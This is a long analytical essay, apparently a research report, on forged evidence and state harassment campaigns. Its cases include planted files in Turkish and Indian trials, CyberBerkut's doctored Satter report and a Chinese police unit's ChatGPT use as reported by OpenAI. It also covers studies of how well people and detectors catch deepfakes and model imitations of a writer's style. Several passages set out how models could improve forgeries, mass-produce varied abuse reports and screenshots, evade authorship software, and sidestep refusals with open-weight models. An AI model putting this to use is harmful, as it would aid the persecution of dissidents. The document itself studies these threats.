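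Experts disagreed about how the documents had arrived. Earlier defence reports blamed malware in emails. Someone had indeed sent Pehlivan such emails, but Arsenal concluded that the intruder had needed physical access to the computer. Arsenal Consulting's *Turkish Journalists Acquitted After Six Years on Trial* claims that many other experts had missed, ignored or misunderstood the tampering. Arsenal was advertising its own work, but the case does show that experts can be right that files were planted and wrong about how, which a prosecutor could attack.

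A court acquitted all 13 defendants on 12 April 2017, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court acquits all 13 suspects in Turkey’s controversial OdaTV case*. The forensic findings may have had little influence on the acquittals. According to the trial monitors' report *Turkey* (2017), the prosecutor had already asked for acquittal because there was too little evidence that Ergenekon existed. The government had also broken with the movement that many people blamed for the case.

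*EGoManiac*, by the security researchers Guerrero-Saade and Tsemakhovich, connects the spyware on the OdaTV computers to a later program called Rad. One of the email addresses in Rad also appears in a prosecution of police officers accused of spying on their colleagues. Zero Day's *Hacking Team Customer in Turkey Was Arrested for Spying on Police Colleagues* covers that prosecution and reports that many questions remain open. A higher court had overturned one officer's conviction and sent the case back for retrial. Police involvement in planting the OdaTV documents is plausible but unproven.

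### Letters on an Indian activist's laptop

On 1 January 2018, critics and supporters of the Indian government clashed near Bhima Koregaon in the state of Maharashtra. Police blamed a banned Maoist party. On 17 April they raided activists' homes and seized the computer of Rona Wilson, whom they arrested in June. They found letters on the computer, including one about a plan to assassinate the prime minister, Narendra Modi. By 2021 the case had 16 defendants, among them lawyers, academics and artists.

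The prosecution treats the letters as the defendants' own. The Pune police, and later the National Investigation Agency (India's counter-terrorism police), cited them as key evidence. The Tribune's *Evidence planted in Bhima Koregaon accused Rona Wilson's computer* describes ten of them as the basis of the case.

In February 2021 Arsenal reported that an intruder had planted those ten letters. Wilson had opened what he thought was a link to a shared file, but it installed NetWire, a remote access program that let the intruder control the laptop for nearly two years. Arsenal recovered the program's logs for 57 separate days, the last of them the day of the seizure, according to The Wire's *Incriminating Letters Were ‘Planted’ on Rona Wilson’s Laptop*. The logs recorded Wilson browsing, entering passwords and writing emails.

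A second report covered 22 more files, which the intruder planted in the days after the violence. According to Jalihal, nobody who handled the laptop had ever created, opened or used them. Arsenal later reported on the hard disk of another defendant, the lawyer Surendra Gadling. The Quint's *Malware Used to Plant Evidence in Bhima Koregaon Accused's Laptop?* quotes Arsenal as saying that the intruder's main goals were "surveillance and incriminating document delivery".

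These findings are more direct than those about the Turkish discs because Arsenal could connect the files to the intruder's sessions on the laptop. A typeface that didn't exist on a file's stated date shows that the date is false, but not how the file reached its owner.

*ModifiedElephant APT and a Decade of Fabricating Evidence*, by a security company's research group, SentinelLabs, links the intrusion to hackers active since at least 2012. SentinelLabs found hundreds of targets, mostly Indian activists, journalists, academics and lawyers. The hackers sent emails about activism or politics with malicious attachments, sometimes several to one person in a day. They created and organised incriminating files on unrelated victims' computers in nearly identical ways, within about fifteen minutes of each other. SentinelLabs did not name a sponsor but said the activity matched the interests of the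 Indian state and coincided with arrests in politically charged cases. This makes official involvement likely, but a private contractor or a rogue unit would leave much the same pattern.

Almost all the evidence that someone planted files in these Indian cases, and much of it in the Turkish ones, comes from Arsenal, which worked for the defence. In *Bhima Koregaon hacking allegations*, Swami (2021) expected the police's own laboratory to contest Arsenal's findings, as happens in any trial. SentinelLabs' research gives those findings some support because it also draws on emails and malware from many other targets, but it relies on Arsenal for what happened on the defendants' computers.

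When the Bombay High Court granted Wilson bail in January 2025, he had been in custody for more than six years and his trial had not begun, so no trial court had decided between the two sides.

### A stolen report with ten extra articles

David Satter is a journalist and Kremlin critic whom Russia banned from the country in 2013. On 7 October 2016 he entered his password on a fake Google page. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a group that calls itself pro-Russian hacktivists, published some of his documents. In *Tainted Leaks* (2017), Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that studies digital attacks on activists and journalists, compares one of the published documents with the original, which Satter provided.

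The original, a report on an investigative project at the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty, listed 14 articles. The forgers removed references to Radio Liberty and extended the list to 24, which made Satter seem to be paying journalists at many outlets to attack the Russian government. The added articles focused on corruption around Vladimir Putin, and several were by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Nearly all of them were real articles that a reader could look up, but they had no connection with Satter's project.

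One of the articles the forgers added had not yet been published, which suggested that they knew about it from surveillance of its author. But Citizen Lab never found a published article that matched the description and thought the forgers might have invented it or guessed.

CyberBerkut had also altered files stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a US grant-making organisation, to make the foundations appear to fund Navalny. The forgers made careless errors, such as entering a sum of money in a budget's column for approval dates and changing "news site" to "news sites" but leaving "an" in front of it. A different website later released unaltered copies of the same documents, which exposed the changes.

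Russian state media presented the Satter document as proof of a CIA plot to start a revolution. The KGB had needed a foreign magazine to print its forgery about Solzhenitsyn, but the Satter forgers were targeting Russians, whom the state could reach through its own news agency.

CyberBerkut published the altered report as pictures of its pages, so there was no file history to examine. Exposing the forgery depended on Satter, who still had the original and was willing to share it. Navalny, whom the forgers had added to the report, would have had no copy. Anyone added to somebody else's stolen document has to rely on its owner in the same way, and the owner may not want to confirm which parts of a private file are real.

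Citizen Lab found 218 targets of the same hacking campaign, linked to at least 39 countries. It argued that reading so much stolen material, in more than a dozen languages, and quickly altering some of it would take the resources of a state. Citizen Lab inferred this from the number of targets, since no outsider observed the staff. If the inference is right, the need for skilled labour limited this kind of operation. A language model could find a useful document in thousands of stolen mailboxes and edit it in its author's style within minutes.

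Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence that the Russian government was responsible, but did not claim to have proved it. The evidence included methods that resembled those of a hacking group that other investigators have attributed to Russia.

### What the forgers needed besides text

Much of the forged text was easy to write. The Indian files included letters, and the forgers of Satter's report mostly added items to a list. Rodrik describes a 2009 case in which a junior officer admitted planting two documents on a Turkish air base's computer system on the instructions of a Gülen follower. One was a genuine document with a passage removed. The difficult part was finding a soldier who could log in. The officer's confession is disputed, because a new lawyer later claimed investigators had obtained it by hypnosis, but it fits the pattern on the OdaTV computers.

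The Sledgehammer files took more work to forge. They filled hundreds of pages and named hundreds of officers. The forgers built on a real seminar, genuine secret papers and an officer's notebook, and people inside the army supplied most of this material. Without it, a capable writer could have produced a coup plan, but not one that fitted those officers' careers.

Getting access to a computer did not always take much skill. SentinelLabs described the Indian hackers' tools as "downright mundane", since anyone could buy or download most of them. The hackers had time to keep writing to the same people until one of them opened an attachment. An AI model could write such emails to thousands of people at once, each in the recipient's language and about a cause the recipient cared about. This would increase the number of computers a police force can enter more than it would improve the planted files.

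The forgers also needed police who would use the files and a court that would accept them. Sledgehammer is the clearest example of a compliant court making up for bad forgery. The files mentioned organisations that did not exist and typefaces that had not been released at the files' supposed dates. The defence pointed this out before the verdict, but the court still convicted 325 people. Better forgeries could hardly have achieved more at that trial. A different court eventually freed the prisoners, when the government had turned against its former allies.

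The Indian letters have not yet been tested at trial. The defendants were charged under an anti-terrorism law, and most stayed in jail awaiting trial. A forgery can therefore do its damage before any judge has heard the experts. By contrast, Chinese operators who showed forged US court papers to a social media company could not rely on their own police or judges, so they needed the company to believe the forgery.

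### What a model would correct

A model would help forgers most with errors in content. Rodrik's wife found the drug company's new name with a search engine, so the forgers could have found it too, but they evidently did not check, perhaps because there were hundreds of pages. A model could check them all and list every company, organisation and law that did not exist in March 2003. It might also introduce later terms itself, because much of its training text was written after 2003.

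An AI model working only from public information would again lack private facts. Some Sledgehammer defendants showed that they had been travelling, or were hundreds of miles from where the files placed them. To avoid such errors, a forger would need each officer's travel and leave records, and somebody inside the army would have to steal them. The defence claimed to have found almost 2,000 contradictions in the digital evidence, and such a model would have left many of them.

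However, a model would not have left "an" in front of "news sites", and it could have imitated Wilson's correspondents from the emails the intruder was already watching him write.

Technical traces come from the machine and the program that saved the file, so the Sledgehammer documents would have contained the Calibri references no matter who wrote the words. An AI agent that operates a computer also leaves records. A model might warn a careless forger about some of these traces, but experienced technicians already knew about them, and an examiner may need to find only one that the forger missed. Examiners can use models too, for example to search a disk for details that do not fit its dates. These cases cannot show which side would gain more from AI, because the forgers worked before capable models existed.

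Some mistakes came from poor coordination between officials, not from the files, and better text would not have prevented them. In another Turkish case that Rodrik describes, prosecutors questioned a defendant about a secret plan before the police had officially discovered it. In yet another, the police's copy of a disc had been made before the search in which they supposedly found the original.

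An AI model helps a forger more with a published leak than with a planted file, because readers of a leak see only the words. In 2017, Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France announced almost at once that a leak of its documents contained fakes, and the electoral authority then advised the media not to repeat the contents. A campaign with a press office can respond that quickly, but the announcement could also cast doubt on genuine documents in the leak.

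If police began planting files on hundreds of minor activists, there would also be too few examiners to check them. Cherne needed weeks to date one typeface, and Arsenal had to write its own software to read the logs on Wilson's laptop. These defendants had lawyers who could obtain a copy of the disk and find an expert to examine it.

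## A Chinese police operation, from its operator's own reports

A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement had the chatbot edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against the state's critics at home and abroad. These reports are a record of the user's own work, which the people who planted files on Turkish and Indian computers did not leave. OpenAI banned the account and described the user's activity in February 2026.

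The user was writing for superiors and had the same reasons to exaggerate as the FBI's field offices. The user was also asking a chatbot to improve the wording. OpenAI has its own interests, since it competes with the Chinese models that the user mentioned. It also describes the prompts mostly in its own words, so readers depend on its choice of what to include. But the user probably did not expect anyone outside the police to read the reports, and some of the figures in them are embarrassing.

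### Claims and public traces

OpenAI's investigators searched the internet for activity that resembled what the user described. They found a good deal of it, but none appeared to come from OpenAI's own models.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| A campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, with its own hashtag | The hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 |
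| A website with personal details of more than 20 dissidents, called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | The same phrase in the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in May 2024 |
| A fake obituary and gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian | An X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", which posted an obituary in August 2023 |
| Thousands of abuse reports against the dissident Hui Bo, and dozens of accounts copying his | A restriction on his X account, and many accounts with his name and picture |
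| Fake accounts in dissidents' names on Bluesky | Five accounts posing as Hui, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches posing as two other critics |
| False claims tying three dissidents to one sex scandal | Posts, apparently starting in mid-2023, that always name the same three people together |
| Posing as US immigration officials, showing forged court papers to a platform, attaching AI-made screenshots to abuse reports | Nothing, because these would have happened in private |

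The hashtag is the best match because it was a rare phrase, roughly "right-wing symbiont", that appeared online in the same weeks as the user's report about it. The obituary is weaker evidence because Voice of America's Chinese service had covered the hoax in October 2023, so anyone could have read about it. Matches like these show that the user knew the details of a campaign, but not that the campaign had the effect the user reported. For example, the restriction on Hui's X account was publicly visible, but only X knows the reason for it.

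One X account supports the claim that the same people attacked foreign politicians and Chinese dissidents. On 19 November 2025 it posted five tweets with the hashtag against Takaichi. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to a tweet by Li Ying, a dissident who posts as "Teacher Li is not your teacher". The replies insulted Li and Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, and accused them of spying for foreigners.

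### Three hundred people in one province

According to one draft report, 300 people in the user's province were running influence operations on Chinese and foreign platforms. Other updates mentioned similar teams in other provinces, so OpenAI infers that the operation has at least hundreds of staff across China. The user also described thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms, many of them fake or directed by the operation. These accounts had supposedly made millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones.

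The updates referred to over 100 tactics, sorted under headings such as manipulating narratives, psychological pressure and exploiting platforms. Operators were to troll dissidents' posts, stir up tension in exile communities, hack livestreams and target people's mental health. The Stasi's directive listed five methods, but the greater length of the Chinese list probably reflects how the police catalogue their work more than any new ideas.

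According to the user, the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork. According to one monthly report, teams had "experimented" with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm even this limited use.

The user's own figures for reach are low. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The user may have meant the 150 as a boast, and some of the shares could have come from the operation's other accounts. OpenAI does not give the period covered or the size of the unit, so the figures can't show how much each operator produced.

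### What the forgeries needed

The screenshots are the only forgeries in these reports that OpenAI mentions in connection with AI. Several others needed little more than office software.

The false news of Jie's death spread on the Chinese internet in August 2023, before the release of either language model that the user named. According to Voice of America, as OpenAI quotes it, the messages included obituaries, gravestones, memorial photographs and mourning halls. Anyone with a photo editor could have made them. Jie could refute the story abroad by posting something, but the operators could begin on networks that their own state controls, where he could not post freely and the user's teams censored unfavourable comments.

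The dissident warned by people posing as US immigration officials was apparently living in the United States. OpenAI does not name the dissident or say whether the impostors telephoned, wrote or appeared in person. Someone whose right to stay depends on the immigration authorities has good reason to fear such a warning, even if it has no basis in American law. A voice model could remove an impostor's accent, and a language model could supply the official wording. The dissident could still call the real agency to check, but might be reluctant to if afraid of deportation.

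Forging county court papers to get a post removed was a sensible idea, even though the social media company could have checked them with the court. A company that receives court documents from many jurisdictions may not know what one small county's papers look like, and its staff may find it easier to remove a post than to make enquiries. The attempt stopped before anyone learned whether the company would believe the papers.

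A false screenshot is easier to get past a moderator. If it shows a public post, the moderator can look for the original, but the accuser can always say the target deleted it. A screenshot of a private message is even harder to check from outside. OpenAI does not describe what the AI-made screenshots showed, so it is unclear whether the operators had thought of this. People could forge screenshots long before image generators existed. A generator's main advantage is variety, because a hundred reports with a hundred different pictures look less like the work of one office.

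Plain-clothes officers also put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as authentic. An image generator could have produced the pictures, but the relatives would not have found posters on their own street, and frightening them may have been much of the purpose.

### How operators reportedly restricted Hui Bo's account

The operation against Hui relied mainly on his own posts. According to the user, operators sent him abusive replies until he argued back. They then filed thousands of reports claiming his answers broke X's rules, hoping to trigger its automated systems. The deception was in making one office's reports look like complaints from thousands of offended strangers. On 29 November 2025, a warning page covered Hui's account, which had 11,055 followers, and visitors had to click past it to read his posts.

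The operators also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find a copy instead. When OpenAI searched for him on X, it found such accounts, and the real one was not among the top results. Some of the copies gave an email address and telephone number that did not appear on his real profile. These could have been his private details, published to invite harassment, or a trap for people trying to reach him.

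On Bluesky, the operation aimed to create accounts under the names of leading dissidents before they moved there. Copying a name and a picture takes a few minutes and does not require a generative model. The fake accounts did not need followers or interesting posts, because they only had to appear in search results.

### Refusing to plan a campaign

In mid-October 2025, after Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, the user asked ChatGPT to help design a campaign to discredit her. She later became Japan's prime minister. The draft plan had six parts:

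- negative comments about her, posted and then amplified
- complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents
- online pressure over the cost of living
- accusations of far-right sympathies
- anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from China
- favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was plainly the same campaign and asked for help polishing it. The report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. The user lost very little from the refusal, because the plan already existed and the user only wanted to improve it.

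The campaign failed anyway. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The tweets that OpenAI found typically drew no engagement, and the campaign's most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Four of the five cartoons in one Pixiv account were labeled as AI-generated.

The operators' first hashtag was also awkward Japanese. In November a more natural version with the same meaning appeared alongside the same memes, and one YouTube channel posted the same video under both hashtags. By 28 November none of the channel's versions of the video had more than four views. This is a tiny sample, but almost nobody watched the video even after the operators corrected the wording, an error that a language model could have caught for them.

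### Refusals and open-weight models

A second account of Chinese operations, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), shows how uneven refusals can be. The first of the two groups of ChatGPT users it describes was probably part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. These users asked for public information about Li Ying and for short comments insulting him, and the models refused to write personal attacks. The models did help them write comments about electricity prices and data centres, which were then posted on X by accounts that were probably fake.

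The second group used terms typical of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish where its members worked. ChatGPT wrote large batches of short Chinese comments for them, including some that harassed dissidents. OpenAI does not explain why ChatGPT wrote these after refusing the comments about Li. The group also asked it to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it.

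When a model refuses a request, users can turn to an open-weight model, and the best of these are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, which the police user named, was 130 days behind when it was released. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

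The gap between closed and open-weight models hardly matters for writing insults. Benchmarks measure how well models do on hard problems, and open-weight models could already write fluent abuse in Chinese when DeepSeek-R1 came out. When a model refuses a task this easy, the user loses only the few minutes it takes to open another program. Refusals could delay a police force longer if it needed something only the newest closed models did well, such as running hundreds of consistent personas for months without supervision. Even then, the delay would last about three or four months, plus the time the force needed to buy hardware and install the open-weight model.

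That last step may take longer than the gap. OpenAI does not date the monthly report that named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. If it is from autumn 2025, like the prompts about Takaichi, the teams were still experimenting with models at least nine months old.

OpenAI could also learn more from the requests its model accepted than from those it refused. The user kept returning with status reports to edit, and these gave investigators the hashtag, the staffing figures and the list of tactics. Stricter refusals might have driven the user away earlier, to a local model that OpenAI could not observe. But each accepted request also helped a police unit with its paperwork, so a company that allows such requests in order to watch the user is giving help in exchange for information. There is no sign that OpenAI deliberately allowed them for this reason.

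It is unclear why these operators used an American service when they had to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. They may have preferred its English or used it out of habit. If it was habit, careless users will keep exposing themselves, and OpenAI will learn about Chinese operations mainly from them.

### The Beijing officers charged in 2023

US prosecutors had already described similar work, using different evidence, in April 2023, when they charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, with conspiring to harass and threaten dissidents in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to the 912 Special Project Working Group and worked from a ministry building in Beijing. Investigators obtained the group's guide for new members and its orders from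 headquarters.

No court has tested these allegations. The defendants are believed to be in China, whose foreign ministry rejected the accusation of transnational repression, a state's coercion of critics abroad. The case is still a useful comparison because the group had been building up its accounts since at least 2016, long before fluent chatbots were available.

The group allegedly created thousands of false personas. Stars and Stripes (2023) lists "Stacey Altman" of Sparks, Nevada, "Susan Miller" of New York and "Bill Giao" of Palo Alto. In a 2021 Facebook exchange under a video attacking a critic who had fled China, "Charlotte Gray" wrote, "Yes, he is a real liar", and "Julie Torres" asked why he was not in jail. Dozens of officers worked in the Beijing offices, which had beds for those on duty round the clock. SC Media reports that the FBI's affidavit describes shifts of four to ten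 officers.

They did no better with the public than the later operation. Many of the profiles had a dozen followers or fewer, judging by the screenshots in Engadget's *DOJ alleges China used a troll farm to target Chinese government critics*. An account that abused a senior American technology executive had none. The personas wrote simple but adequate English. A language model would have made them more varied but would not have given them an audience.

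The group had more success when it did not have to persuade anyone. Its members joined an online meeting of democracy activists and drowned it out with loud music, screaming and threats. In another meeting, held to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre, they posted threats in the chat. In China the police put one dissident's father under house arrest. Prosecutors unsealed a second complaint at the same time, about Chinese efforts to suppress dissidents' meetings on an American video platform. OpenAI notes that Chinese officers had recruited a security engineer at a Western communications company. An insider like this reduces a state's need to send the company forged court papers.

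An operator could easily claim credit for an outcome it did not cause. Under a standing order from headquarters, the group's personas demanded that US authorities arrest a critic whose description closely matches the businessman Guo Wengui. In March 2023, US authorities arrested Guo on fraud charges. An officer could have reported the arrest as a success, but no published evidence suggests that a few obscure accounts had anything to do with it.

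### Why the public ignored the posts

These accounts had almost no followers, and platforms kept deleting them. Models that write better or faster don't solve either problem. The June 2026 groups, which used ChatGPT directly, again drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI also found that, in a Russian network, posts written in a single batch reached very different numbers of people depending on who posted them.

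Forgers can reach a platform's reporting system much more easily than they can reach the public. Anyone can submit a complaint, and the platform has to process it in some way, so a forger needs neither followers nor a trusted newspaper. The operators can also see whether Hui's account has acquired a warning page, and if it hasn't, they can change their wording and try again the next day. The Stasi had to wait for an informer to report whether a rumour had worked.

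Generative models would therefore be more useful for writing complaints than for writing propaganda. A platform that counts complaints must decide whether they come from different people, and identical wording exposes the operation. A model can write each complaint in the voice of a different offended user and attach a different screenshot. Platforms can respond by giving less weight to the number of complaints and having staff read more of the disputed cases. This would cost them money and slow the handling of genuine complaints, including those from dissidents about their harassers.

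Harassment can also reach its target even if no one else sees it, because the target sees the replies and private messages. The user described sending terrorist images to one pro-Taiwan account on X and posting hostile comments about it from more than 50 fake accounts. The evidence that such pressure worked comes almost entirely from the operators. Their reports mention dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up completely, and accounts that platforms took down. OpenAI could check only a few of these claims. The three X accounts it names, Li's, Hui's and the pro-Taiwan one, were all still active on 30 November 2025.

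Those three may be unusually stubborn. Anyone who gave up would be harder to find, and the reports, as OpenAI describes them, do not name such people. If some did fall silent, the cause is uncertain, because the user repeatedly stressed combining online attacks with offline pressure. Inside China, that pressure included arrest, interrogation, and accusations made to employers and landlords. A dissident in California might stop posting because of online harassment or because a frightened parent called.

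### Why it still took hundreds of people

The user claimed both systematic use of AI and hundreds of staff. One explanation is that the AI did less than the user implied, since teams "experimenting" with a model have not yet reorganised their work around it. Another is that the police did not want to cut staff, because a larger team can seem more important to the officials who fund it. The 300 may also include people who spent only part of their time on these operations.

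A better explanation is that much of the work was not writing. People had to open accounts with working email addresses, replace them after each wave of deletions, watch the targets, file reports and follow up with platforms. They also had to approach influencers, put up posters, question relatives and account for all of it to their superiors. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT for internal performance reviews as well as social media posts.

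According to the Justice Department, the 912 group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without being detected by platforms or their users. The group could set topics centrally and use a written guide to teach newcomers to open accounts, but the rewards suggest that believable accounts that survived were scarce.

The contractor's team in the June 2026 account was working on the same problem. One of its internal reports about Facebook recommended building trustworthy personas around daily life, keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that the platform would not notice the coordination. Its members asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms at once. They also posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers in the United States, and had ChatGPT write messages urging a YouTuber to have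 a former Chinese police officer talk about American failures. If that had worked, the YouTuber would have unknowingly spread their message to his own audience.

Software that could open accounts, keep them active for months and replace the ones that platforms removed would save much of this labour. OpenAI recorded the request for login code but not whether the code worked. Such software would not help with the posters or the visits to relatives, for which the police already had officers in every province.

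## Experiments on fakes, imitation and doubt

The Chinese police operators could see that X had put a warning page over an account, but not what readers of their posts believed. Researchers can measure beliefs in an experiment because they choose who sees what and ask everyone the same questions. They have tested how well people and software detect fakes, how well models imitate a particular person, whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive, and whether knowing about fakes makes people doubt genuine evidence.

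### How well people spot fakes

Most people can barely tell AI-made material from the real thing. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Material | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 52.0% | 37–66% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42–65% |
| Video | 57.3% | 48–67% |
| Audio | 62.1% | 38–83% |
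| All four | 55.5% | 49–62% |

All of these intervals include 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The averages also mix good fakes with bad ones. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which participants caught 71 per cent of the easy fake videos but only 25 per cent of the very difficult ones. A forger can make fifty versions and send the best, so the averages probably overstate how well people detect the fakes they are sent.

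Average accuracy was similar in later work on faces. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found 56.1 per cent accuracy. People recognised real faces better than fake ones.

However, faces from newer generators are not always harder to spot. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on five generators. Participants who saw one picture at a time were right 56 to 58 per cent of the time with StyleGAN2 (a program from 2020), 75 to 82 per cent with GPT-5's image generator and almost 90 per cent with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer pictures looked too polished, which untrained people notice, while the older program's mistakes were in small details such as mismatched earrings.

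StyleGAN2 generates random faces, though, so a forger could use it for the profile picture of a "Susan Miller" of New York but not for a scene with a known dissident in it. The study also used the pictures exactly as the generators produced them, whereas a forger could pick the least polished ones or add grain.

Training improved scores in most cases, and it generally helped more when it matched the program that made the pictures. General advice about fake faces raised accuracy on StyleGAN2's pictures from about 57 to 68 per cent but made no significant difference with GPT-5's. Participants who learned the typical flaws of GPT-5's pictures improved their accuracy on them from 82 to 94 per cent. Most people who see a smear do not know which program made the picture, so they would have to rely on the general advice.

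Fake videos, by contrast, have become harder to catch. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos each (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). The videos showed everyday scenes, and half were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 per cent of the time. On average, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by 13 percentile points. Those who were too sure of particular answers were more willing to share the videos and more likely to believe they were real.

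In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on five-second silent clips of one person speaking, as if in an interview, an official statement or a webcam message. These clips are closer to what a political forger would want. People recognised 52.6 per cent of the AI clips as fake, compared with 70 to 75 per cent in two other recent collections.

The participants did better than guessing, although the researchers call their 52.6 per cent detection rate for fakes near chance. They recognised 76 per cent of the real clips and labelled only 24 per cent of them fake, whereas someone guessing would have labelled the same share of both kinds fake. Their average accuracy on real and fake clips was about 64 per cent, close to what Xue and colleagues found. People can therefore tell fakes from real clips to some extent, but they miss almost half of the fakes.

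Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners identified an AI voice as artificial about 60 per cent of the time. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices, but the listeners still could not tell them from real ones.

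### How well software spots fakes

Detection software often fails on video from generators that its training data did not cover. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They used a standard score, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The nine scored between 76 and 94 per cent on another collection of face swaps and talking faces, but between 44 and 70 per cent on clips from recent generators. Such generators make the whole scene, so there may be no join between a false face and a real head for the software to find.

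*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors, each set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine videos. On average, the detectors caught between 3 and 8 per cent of the fakes, depending on which AI generator had made them. Flagging 5 per cent of all videos at random would have caught 5 per cent of the fakes.

Commercial detectors probably do better, though not well enough to settle a dispute. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. No commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy, and freely available detectors lost about half of their usual score. A newspaper could treat a detector's result as one clue among several, but a defendant facing prison would need much more, such as the file history that Arsenal recovered from Rona Wilson's laptop.

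### Writing in one person's style

Making a letter seem to come from a named comrade is harder than writing fluent prose. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models could imitate 100 ordinary Amazon customers. For each customer, the models were given three reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and asked to write a new review of a different kind of product in the same style. Some prompts only asked for an imitation. Others explained which features of style to copy and told the model not to reuse the customer's sentences.

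The researchers then tested the imitations with authorship software, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same person usually end up close together. They had first run it on genuine reviews to find the distance that best separated pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors. They counted an imitation as successful if it fell within that distance of the customer's real reviews.

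| Model | Imitations that passed as the customer's own |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Five of the six models wrote reviews that were, on average, less similar to the customer's own reviews than another customer's were. Gemini did better, mostly by copying. It reproduced around 700 of the customers' sentences word for word under each type of prompt, including the type that forbade copying. The researchers found 58 exact matches when they compared the customers' own reviews with one another in the same way.

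A forger might not mind the copying, because a forged letter that reuses a comrade's real phrases could easily convince someone who has never seen them. Copying is riskier if the recipient has the original letters and can see that whole sentences are the same.

The result probably understates what a security service could do now. The models date from around the end of 2025, and the researchers chose simple methods because they expected most wrongdoers to do the same. They also report that further training a model on one author's writing works well, and a service with a stolen mailbox would have far more than three reviews to train it on. In an earlier study they cite, a more elaborate attack with open models evaded authorship software up to 78 per cent of the time.

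Gupta and Ishihara made the test easier for the models by choosing the 100 customers whose own reviews were most alike. Even within that group, the models did worse with the less consistent writers. According to their summary of *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models imitated ordinary people better in news articles and emails than in forums and blogs. If so, a formal email from an organisation's treasurer would be easier to forge than a late-night message from a friend, unless the message was too short to show much style.

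Gupta and Ishihara trained a program on all the reviews to identify each one's source, either a human or one of the six models. It was right 87 per cent of the time and recognised more than 95 per cent of the human reviews. Many of its best clues were contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several of these appear twice in the list of clues, probably because some writers use straight apostrophes and others curly ones. A forger could remove the apostrophe clue with a single search and replace.

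Human readers are easier to fool than software. Gupta and Ishihara cite two studies in which people failed to notice that a model was imitating an individual. This matters because most forged letters never reach an expert. The husband in St Louis, for example, had no authorship software. The forged Wałęsa papers were an exception, because the Polish Interior Ministry's handwriting experts tested them before anyone used them.

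### Speaking in one person's voice

Cloned voices resemble the original more closely than imitated prose does. Barrington and colleagues played listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. According to their 2024 preprint, the typical listener said yes to 83 per cent of the pairs that matched a speaker with a clone of their voice, but to 11 per cent of the pairs with two different, similar-sounding people.

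*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger experiment, gives a lower figure. It collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. Tang and Groh used a commercial program to clone each voice from a recording of about 12 seconds.

| Pair of recordings | Listeners who heard one person |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of the same speaker | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same speaker | 59% |
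| Real recordings of two different speakers | 26% |

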